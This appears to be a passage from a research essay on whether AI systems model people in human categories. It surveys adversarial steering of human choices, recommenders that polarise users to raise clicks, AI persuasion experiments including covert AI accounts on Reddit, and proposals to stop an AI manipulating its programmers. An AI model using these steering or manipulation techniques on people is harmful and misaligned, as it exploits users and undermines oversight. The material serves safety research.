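Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the clearest test, reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a small network, the imitator, to predict people's choices in simple tasks. They then trained a second network to choose inputs that steered the imitator's choices towards a set target. This took far more trials than real people could have completed. Finally, they tested the steering network on new volunteers.

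In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the steering network determined whether each square would pay. Its objective was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. People chose the target on 70 per cent of trials.

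Simulations with the imitator show how the steering network did this. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The steering network learned to put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

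In another task, people saw 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The steering network controlled only the order of the shapes, which it arranged to cause mistakes. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by habit, but still spread them out. People would probably have stayed alert if the rare shapes had come in a short burst.

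The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send some to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner chooses how much to return. The steering network played the partner. When the researchers rewarded it for its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When they rewarded it for an equal outcome, it repaid more and people invested more as the game went on.

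| Task | People the imitator learned from | People steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Target chosen on 70% of trials, against a 50% baseline |
| Circles and triangles | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, own earnings | 232 | 209 | Partner earned more than with random repayments |
| Trust game, equal outcome | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

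The steering was specific to how people learn. Dezfouli and his colleagues trained another steering network against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. When tested on the imitator of human players, that network got the target chosen 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the network trained for humans.

### What did the steering network represent?

In the two-square task and the trust game, the steering network received the imitator's internal state (at most ten numbers) and the imitator's estimate of what the person would do next. It also received simple facts about the game, such as the round or the number of rewards already assigned. It had no words and no information about what people thought they were doing.

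Even so, those few numbers might include something like trust. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, so an imitator that predicts their investments must keep some record of the partner's behavior. A folk psychologist might call that record the investor's trust in the partner. Similarly, the single number in Ji-An and colleagues' smallest networks resembles a preference.

The experiment with circles and triangles is a clearer case. The steering network received only the trial number and a count of the shapes it had already shown, so it had no information about the person at the keyboard, not even which keys they had pressed. Its schedule of shapes contained what it had learned about people in general. This is about as close as an experiment can come to influence without a concept of a person, though the influence amounted to about two extra mistakes in 350 trials.

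This work dates from 2020, and researchers have since applied similar methods to more realistic decisions. Some have modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. Many participants noticed nothing odd. Others use models of participants' behaviour to design rules meant to benefit whole groups. *Deep mechanism design*, an article on such methods, warns that people who know their behaviour will train the system may act differently to get rules they prefer. A model fitted to people who don't know they are being steered may therefore work less well once they find out.

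### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

Dezfouli and his colleagues specified what their network should make people do. A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products a user sees, might learn to change people without being given such a goal.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They tested this with a problem that involves no people. A program has to guess two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this, but they often did when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced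 the worst-scoring programs with copies of the best.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated the same problem with political news. Their recommender offers each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for clicks. The simulated users become more attached to their own side when they see articles from the other side, an effect the researchers based on studies of social media.

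A little arithmetic shows why annoying someone can pay. Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. If the recommender shows her 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. Now suppose that ten right-wing articles would raise her rate for left-wing ones to 75 per cent, the highest the simulation allows. If the recommender shows her those ten first and then 20 left-wing articles, it can expect:

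10 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks

The Q-learning algorithm found this strategy for four of the five simulated users, all except the centrist. With left-wing users, it first tested their reactions, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, and later took advantage of their stronger loyalty to the left.

The algorithm kept a record of a user's recent clicks and learned which recommendations led to more of them. It had no variable for the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender can't tell them apart until they react differently to something else. It could still learn a sequence of articles that would change what Alice believes, without representing her beliefs.

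These simulations show that such a strategy can arise, but not how often it does, because the researchers built in the ways that users could change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also used simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single point, and one optimized only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and his colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

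Experiments on real platforms have since measured parts of the process. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix made a different category, such as unscripted shows, more prominent for each of eight groups of about a million users. This is a good way to measure how recommendations affect what people choose to watch, but it is much less informative about whether their tastes stay different afterwards.

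*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to showing a lasting effect. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause, and the recommender learned from users' responses and rearranged their feeds. The change in engagement outlasted the campaign, although nobody had planned that. However, the campaign may have revealed interests that users already had, helping the recommender to serve them, rather than making users want something new because it was easier to supply.

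### Images that work on the viewer's eye

A system can also influence people without modelling them at all. Adversarial images are pictures with small changes calculated to make an image-recognition network misclassify them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that such changes also affect how people classify the pictures, though far less than they affect machines.

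The networks in such experiments have human categories for objects but no model of the person looking at the picture. The changes to the pictures affect people because human vision and the networks are sensitive to some of the same details. An AI that shares some of a person's weaknesses can find them by studying itself.

Other researchers have designed stimuli to affect the brain directly. Gwern.net's *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory* lists work by Ponce and colleagues on evolving "super stimuli" for real neurons, and by Yuan and colleagues on adversarial images for the primate brain. The target of such work can be the activity of a nerve cell, which is not a human category. But making a cell fire, or making a vase look slightly more like a cat, falls far short of getting someone to open a door.

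### Persuasion in words

Much stronger evidence of influence comes from conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The changes below are relative to a chat about something non-political:

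| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

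The AI's main advantage was apparently the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

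*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, provides similar evidence. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points. Its effect was not detectably weaker than that of an AI told to persuade. The effect was much smaller when the researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

These results suggest that a persuader may not need to understand the individual listener very well, because facts about the topic account for much of the persuasion. But those facts involve many human categories. An argument about immigration or charity mentions families, laws, promises and needs, and the listener has to recognise what the argument is about.

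Replying to a particular person also seems to make a system more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. This might be because the model answered each person's objections, which requires some grasp of what they believe, or because it gave them more to read.

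Some systems have used human categories explicitly. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI-generated accounts in a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted over 1,500 comments and tailored them to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from earlier posts. These profiles show which categories the system used, but not whether it would have been less persuasive without them.

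### How far does persuasion carry outside experiments?

People in persuasion experiments agree to talk about a chosen subject, often for ten minutes or more. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. For eight weeks, some of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for other participants who had one openly persuasive conversation.

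Even the effects of open persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changing what people say may also be different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

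In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. To influence people in daily life, a system first has to get their attention. This is easier for a recommender, which people already open several times a day.

### Has anyone shown strong persuasion without human categories?

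The strong results in open conversation all come from language models. These models learned from human writing and produce sentences about human affairs, so their success can't show that a system without human categories would do as well. It also doesn't prove that they reason with those categories.

Dezfouli's method may not extend to conversation, because there are too many possible sentences to record how people respond to each one. His steering network had four options at each step of the two-square task, since each square could either carry a reward or not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but nearly every sentence the system considered would still be missing from its records. It would need some way to tell which new sentences will affect people as familiar ones did, and their meaning is the obvious guide. Wentworth's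 imaginary AI avoids this problem by simulating the listener's response to every sound, but no real machine can do that.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. A reason must be in terms the listener understands, so a persuader must at least be able to speak in human categories. A hidden schedule of rewards, however, gives the person nothing to inspect. If a system had no human categories at all, its influence would therefore mostly be the kind that people can't examine or answer.

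### Would withholding models of minds protect people?

Yudkowsky has proposed making an advanced AI safer by limiting what it can know about minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and is not allowed to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still understand physical objects and technology extremely well. The name refers to behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what happens inside the mind.

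Limits on modelling minds are meant to prevent several problems. An AI with a detailed model of its programmers might manipulate them. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, and the AI could harm it. The limits might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself.

Dezfouli's experiments suggest that the restriction would have to be very strict to prevent manipulation. A network with ten internal numbers is not conscious, so a rule against simulating conscious minds would allow it. The comparison with Skinner also fits, because Skinner studied how the timing of rewards shapes behaviour, and the steering network used that timing to control people's choices. Arbital separately requires that any model of the programmers be too poor for psychological manipulation, but a very poor model may be enough to manipulate people in narrow tasks.

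A ban on modelling minds may also fail to stop recommenders from influencing people, because they may not model minds at all. Kasirzadeh and Evans' algorithm stored clicks and learned which articles to show. An inspector who searched it for a model of the user's beliefs would find none, even though it polarised the simulated users.

A stricter designer might allow the AI to model only physics. In principle this gives no protection, since Wentworth's AI deals with people through physics alone. In practice, simulating a brain takes so much computation that people would be protected from that particular method. The AI would then have reason to look for patterns that take less computation to model, and people leave patterns in almost everything they touch. An AI that manages a power station, for instance, has to predict when demand will rise, which depends on when people come home and cook. Arbital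 recognises that the designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something that humans partly affect.

The restriction might still help. If the strongest influence in conversation depends on what language models learn from human writing, an AI without that knowledge would probably be much worse at persuading people. But it would also be much worse at understanding what people want from it, and Arbital accepts that this would block some obvious ways of making even a limited AI follow instructions properly. A commenter on the article doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness. The commenter also thinks that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

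Designers could instead limit what the system can do to people, or what it gains by changing them. Hackenburg and colleagues' speed limit removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters without removing any of its knowledge. Krueger and colleagues tried moving their programs between separate copies of the environment, so that a program that changed one copy would not be there to benefit. This worked in their simple tests but not in their simulation of a recommender.

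Carroll and colleagues' remedy relies on modelling users' preferences to protect them, so it conflicts with the idea of withholding models of minds. They trained a model to estimate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, and compared this with how the preferences would change if users saw random items. They penalised the recommender for large differences. In their simulation, the penalised recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

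## Does efficient prediction force a system towards human categories?

A system that can't simulate every molecule has to predict people from summaries. Wentworth argues that the structure of the world makes a few summaries far more useful than the rest, so machines and people should arrive at the same ones. He and the researcher David Lorell have proved parts of this argument, and other researchers have proved that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment. None of these theorems is about beliefs, promises or consent, so their implications for human categories depend on further assumptions.

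### Which information travels

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that under the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds should converge on shared abstractions. These should mostly be the ones humans use, and they should come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance. His mathematics at the time addressed the claim about distance and did not yet deal with minds.

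His main result was the telephone theorem. We can picture a series of ever larger spheres around the clerk. Anything about her that affects the world outside a sphere has to pass through it. Information about her can be lost between one sphere and the next, but none can be added, so the total can never rise. It can't fall below zero either, so the losses must eventually shrink to almost nothing. Far from her, the only information left is the kind that passes from each sphere to the next almost perfectly. The exact motion of the air she breathes out is lost within a few metres, but her name and job title can cross a continent because people and computers copy them accurately.

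The information about something that survives at a distance can depend on the direction. Wentworth's interviewer suggested a house with an antenna that beams out *The Simpsons*, and Wentworth replied that the episode would be a natural abstraction within the beam but not elsewhere. Similarly, information about the clerk's mood reaches her colleague at the next desk, and information about her salary reaches her bank.

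Human values are a harder case than trees or people because they are a property of a person, not a separate thing. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth compared them to a tree's branching pattern, which is one component of the information that "tree" summarises. He gave a 70 per cent chance that human values have a simple embedding, and his largest source of doubt was how to treat such properties. He also thought natural abstraction might be the wrong way to approach the subject altogether. His estimate extrapolates largely from how often networks had already learned concepts such as "tree".

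Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images. A learner with no expectations about which groupings make sensible concepts would need roughly that many labelled examples to learn "apple", but a baby needs only one or two, so babies must start with strong expectations. Wentworth thinks these reflect the structure of the world, but they might also reflect the way evolution built human brains, in which case a machine wouldn't necessarily share them.

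### Three kinds of clerk

The nine-cell clerk shows what a system gains by throwing information away. She opens the door if at least five cells are on, and the short tone switches on cells 1 to 3, the long one cells 1 to 5. If we sort her 512 microstates by what the door does after each sound, only three classes remain:

| Silence | Short tone | Long tone | Microstates | In ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
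| Opens | Opens | Opens | 256 | Already convinced |
| Stays shut | Opens | Opens | 200 | Persuadable by the short tone |
| Stays shut | Stays shut | Opens | 56 | Not persuadable by the short tone |

The first count follows from symmetry. Switching every cell to its opposite turns a state with five or more cells on into one with four or fewer, and vice versa, so half of the 512 states open the door in silence. After the short tone, cells 1 to 3 are on, and the door stays shut only if at most one of the other six is on. There are seven such patterns (all six off, or any one of them on). Each can occur with any of the eight original patterns of cells 1 to 3, so the door stays shut in 7 × 8 = 56 states. In the remaining 200 states, the short tone opens a door that would stay shut in silence.

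Storing the microstate takes nine bits, but storing only the class takes 1.38 bits on average with an efficient code and still lets the AI always pick the quietest sound that works.

Computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information about their past, calls classes like these causal states. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. Causal states are the smallest summary that loses no predictive power, since any other summary that predicts equally well must contain at least the same distinctions. Here the microstate replaces the history, and what can happen next includes the door's response to each of the three sounds.

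An AI with more sounds needs finer classes. Suppose its speaker can also make a knock that switches on cells 7 to 9. The 200 states then split into 163 in which either the short tone or the knock works and 37 in which only the short tone does. The 56 split into 37 in which the knock works and 19 in which the AI needs the long tone. If the AI had a separate sound for every possible set of cells, it would need 257 classes. The convinced states would still share one class, because switching on more cells never closes the door. Each of the 256 unconvinced states would need its own class, because for any two of them, some sound would open the door in one and not in the other.

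Adding an outcome to predict can split even the convinced states. Suppose the AI must also predict whether the clerk will phone her manager afterwards, which she does if cell 9 is on. The three classes become six, and the 256 convinced states divide into 163 in which she phones and 93 in which she doesn't.

Memory limits don't necessarily push the AI back towards her belief either. Say it must always get the door open, has room for just one bit about her, and wants to make as little noise as possible. It could record whether she is convinced, then stay silent if she is and play the long tone if she isn't. Or it could record whether the short tone would work, then play the short tone if so and the long one if not. Let the short tone cost one unit of noise:

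| Cost of the long tone | Average cost if the bit is "convinced" | Average cost if the bit is "short tone would work" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 units | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The best single category is the human one when the long tone carries the lower penalty, but when it carries the higher penalty, the best is a category people have no word for. An AI with no penalty for noise could play the long tone every time and would need no information about the clerk.

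A system that needs to save memory therefore has a strong reason to drop most of the physical detail. Which distinctions it keeps depends on what it can do and what it is trying to achieve. This would lead an AI to human categories only if it were like people in these respects, or if the same few distinctions mattered for nearly every purpose.

### When must two minds share a variable?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be certain that its concepts also exist in another's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice can be certain that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's if it meets two conditions:

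- **Mediation.** Once someone knows Λ, X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature comes close. In a closed box of gas that has had time to settle, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives nearly the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once an observer knows the temperature, learning the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk adds almost no information about the other, so the temperature also mediates between them.

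The first theorem is that a variable which mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant across them. Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so X₁ and X₂ vary independently once its value is fixed. Alice can still compute her variable from either one and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can agree every time only if neither varies, so Bob's value must determine Alice's.

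The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol has a coin that might be biased to any degree. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually tell what she noted, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines her note to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

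The second theorem is that only natural latents can give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since it accounts for everything it has in common with X₂, or he could use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob compresses nothing when he uses X₁ in this way. If X₁ is the microstate of a chunk of gas, he is much like Wentworth's quantum-field AI. His model contains the temperature, because someone could calculate it from what he stores, but he may never use it. The theorems apply to him just as they do to an agent that thinks in terms of temperature.

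Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect real systems to use natural latents too. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observables share. So a system that takes in one observable, passes what it has learned through a narrow channel and predicts the other will tend to pass on the natural latent. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from either observable alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

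### What the guarantee leaves out

Alice and Bob must agree about how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and they must make the same predictions about both. The theorems allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy but assume that the predictions match. That assumption fits poorly with a highly capable AI, which matters to this debate largely because it might predict people much better than people can. But the predictions need to match only for X₁ and X₂, so a person and an AI could share predictions about whether the office door will open today and disagree about next year.

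The guarantee also doesn't limit how long or complicated the translation is. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, it would still be a function of his variables, but Alice couldn't read it without the key. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so optimal behaviour alone doesn't produce recognisable structure inside. He expected the structure to come from training and evolution, because they tend to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the system or its data.

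In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth lists further gaps. Natural latents identify the information a system must pass around, but reveal much less about how the system will represent it. They may also show which variables should appear in a high-level law, such as the one relating a gas's pressure and temperature, without giving the law itself. For people, that would mean having variables for what the clerk believes and wants but no rule for how the two combine to make her act, and folk psychology consists largely of such rules.

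### Is a belief a natural latent?

None of the examples in *Natural Latents* is a belief or a desire, but the toy clerk has a belief we can test. If no one plays a tone, her belief that the caller is the manager is an exact natural latent between her nine cells and the door. Anyone who sees the cells, or sees whether the door opens, can tell whether she believes it. Once they know that, they can learn nothing more about the door from the cells.

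Both conditions fail when the AI plays the short tone. The door then opens in 456 of the 512 states, and she already held the belief in only 256 of those, or 56 per cent, so seeing it open leaves an observer almost as uncertain about her belief as before. Among the states in which she didn't hold the belief, the details of her cells still help to predict whether the door opens. Her belief is therefore a natural latent for an AI that only watches, but not for one that plays the short tone. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI's concepts will match human ones better for pure prediction than for action.

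A real belief affects many actions. The clerk may say "come in" over the intercom, reach for the latch and text a colleague. Any one of these actions can mislead an observer about what she believes. All of them also depend on her mood, so her belief alone doesn't explain everything they have in common. A latent variable that did explain it would combine what she believes, how she feels and perhaps how tired she is, and it might not separate neatly into the categories people use.

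Lasting traits should be easier to infer from separate pieces of evidence than passing thoughts are. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but the first 500 of 1,000 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate. Similarly, if the clerk never opens the door to salesmen, a system could probably learn this from the log for any one year. A belief that lasts ten seconds may never leave two separate pieces of evidence that are each enough to identify it. On this reasoning, efficient prediction favours concepts such as character, habit and long-standing preference more clearly than concepts of the passing thoughts that folk psychology also relies on.

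### Capable agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. This model is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state.

In their proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose the clerk answers a ring with a probability of 0.7, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to work it out from an agent's behaviour. The researcher has the agent choose its goal for the next 100 rings by first pressing a blue or red button. If it presses blue, the door must open at most k times, and if it presses red, more than k times. A competent agent will press red when k is 20 and blue when k is 90. As the researcher raises k, an ideal agent switches from red to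 blue at 70, which reveals the probability.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a margin of error. Suppose that for every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.022 for 1,001 steps. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not provide any information about these probabilities. Even long-range agents may have poor models of very rare events.

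In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of the world. For such agents, the proof requires δ to be less than one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't act at random. Each of these goals offers a choice between two sequences of steps.

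Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices reveal how the hidden states change because, as Cifuentes explains, its goals refer to those states. An agent that reliably makes the right first choice must know which result is more likely, although it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

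Because the theorem depends on how someone states the goals, it doesn't show whether a capable agent needs human categories. The mathematician chooses the list of states before the proof begins. A capable agent must contain probabilities about microstates if the list consists of microstates, and about a clerk's belief if the list includes "the clerk believes that the caller is the manager". Richens and colleagues also say that they recover the true behaviour of the environment, not the model that the agent uses to choose actions, and that they haven't shown that the agent plans with a model at all.

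The theorem might still be useful for understanding assistants. An AI that reliably carried out long tasks involving consent, promises and companies would need accurate information about what happens to these things. But the proof also assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Descriptions in human categories rarely meet the first condition. For example, "she agreed to the meeting" leaves out much that affects whether she will turn up. The second condition fails because some changes, such as a death or a broken promise, can't be reversed.

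### Could better predictors agree with each other and not with us?

AIs could converge on the same categories without converging on human ones. Two AIs with the same speaker and the same dislike of noise would both sort the clerk's states into groups of 256, 200 and 56. They could translate each other's categories perfectly, but a folk psychologist would recognise only the first group as a belief.

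The interview with Wentworth gives a real example of a system with categories suited to its own needs. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration around it is rising or falling. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A biologist who drops a sugar cube into the dish has a concept of the cube, but the bacterium reaches it with little more than a record of recent change. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as predicting convergence among "a wide variety of cognitive systems". Bacteria are a problem for that version only if they count as cognitive systems. Wentworth is mostly interested in agents that affect things far away, which would probably exclude bacteria.

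A highly capable AI differs from people in the opposite direction, because it can keep track of more. Under *The Plan*, a commenter suggests that people explain things with simple diagrams because human minds can't follow many interacting causes at once. For example, methanol freezes at −98 °C, and nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it isn't −96 °C. A computer simulation gives the right answer, but a diagram of the causes would have a vast number of arrows. Another commenter replies that rules of thumb might explain why methanol doesn't freeze at, say, −108 °C. Both may be right, in which case any good predictor would share people's rough categories but also have many finer ones that people couldn't follow.

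Another commenter on the same essay accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on a particular kind of mind. "Love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural for humans and less so for an AI. This objection is weaker for an AI that must predict people than for one that has little to do with them. Jokes affect what people watch, repeat and pay for, so a good predictor of human behaviour needs some way to tell what people will find funny, even if it finds nothing funny itself.

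### Physics leaves room for choice

Wentworth's favourite example, a gas, depends on the observer more than it first appears to. In *The Plan*, he argues that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles soon contain everything that any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, could use to predict its motion. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty so quickly that all other information is lost.

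This argument is strong once the gas has settled, but someone still has to choose how long to wait and which parts to compare. The same sound wave may be passing through two neighbouring chunks of air, and an observer who cares about the next millisecond needs to know about it. Different choices also give different summaries of the clerk. A heating engineer needs to know that she gives off about 100 watts, an epidemiologist whether she is infectious, and a caller whether she will come to the door. An AI that predicted all these things might contain the caller's categories among thousands of others.

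Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents will help scientists choose concepts that survive a change of theory, as Newton's gravity survives within Einstein's. The history of physics partly supports this hope. Galileo's rule that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate is only approximately true in Newton's theory, because gravity weakens with height, by about 0.3 per cent at ten kilometres. Newton's concept of mass survived less well in some respects. He could add the masses of two objects to get the mass of the pair, but in Einstein's theory, two particles of light flying apart have mass as a pair even though neither has mass individually.

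The old concepts still work well in the conditions they came from, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for approximation. But physicists had to decide which quantities the new theory should reproduce, how accurately and under what conditions. Anyone translating "person" into an AI's ontology would face similar decisions. The ordinary concept works well for the clerk at her desk, but we have never had to use it to decide how many people there are after someone copies her brain.

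### People act on their own categories

The argument for convergence is stronger for human affairs than for many other subjects, because people use these categories to decide what to do. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that people behave enough like goal-seeking agents that any predictor can save a lot of computation by representing what a person is trying to get. The commenter therefore expects an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour to represent human values fairly explicitly.

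Another commenter objected that what people say they value often differs from what they pursue. The first replied that a good predictor would represent both, because people use their stated values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do even when they fail to live up to those values. The first commenter also argued that a system can more easily predict someone who is struggling to explain what they want if it has worked out what they are trying to say, just as someone who knows the right answer to a maths problem can more easily predict students' mistakes.

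The same reasoning extends to promises, marriages and companies. A bank lends to a company because the bank's staff and software treat the company as a single borrower, and a court may enforce a promise because it classifies certain words as a contract. A predictor that ignored these categories would have to recover their effects from the behaviour of everyone who uses them. Its variables might divide things up somewhat differently, but any efficient predictor would benefit from tracking what people count as a promise or a company.

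## What do today's AI models use when they model people?

Researchers can look inside today's networks to check whether they represent people in human categories. Most study large language models, where they have found representations of what characters believe, who the user is and how people feel. Fewer studies have shown that a model relies on these representations.

### How to look for a concept in a network

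While a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word (or piece of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers, called the model's activity. Researchers can train a probe to read a property, such as the user's gender, from these numbers. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a mixture of a few "features" from a large learned set, and then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. As with the image models that count objects, both methods show only that the activity contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers must change the activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

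A probe can also succeed because the text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a simple program reaches from surface features such as which words appear, and the ceiling is the best score anything could reach from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

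In one case, researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using sentences that compare numbers, then tested them on sentences about Spanish translations. The probes were right 97 per cent of the time, while a program that learned from the wording alone was right 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the ceiling is 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Other well-known probes do worse by this measure:

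| What the probe reads | Accuracy from surface features | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true, on a new topic | 49% | 97% |
| Othello board, as "mine" and "theirs" | 81% | 99% |
| Othello board, as black and white | 80% | 74% |
| User's age, gender, education and status | 92–98% | 94–98% |

The Othello probes read a network that learned the board game from lists of moves. Discs change colour during the game, and the surface features record who placed each disc but not its later colour changes. The last row matters most for models of people. Its conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's traits, so those traits could be identified from the words alone. Garg concludes that such scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

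### What a character believes

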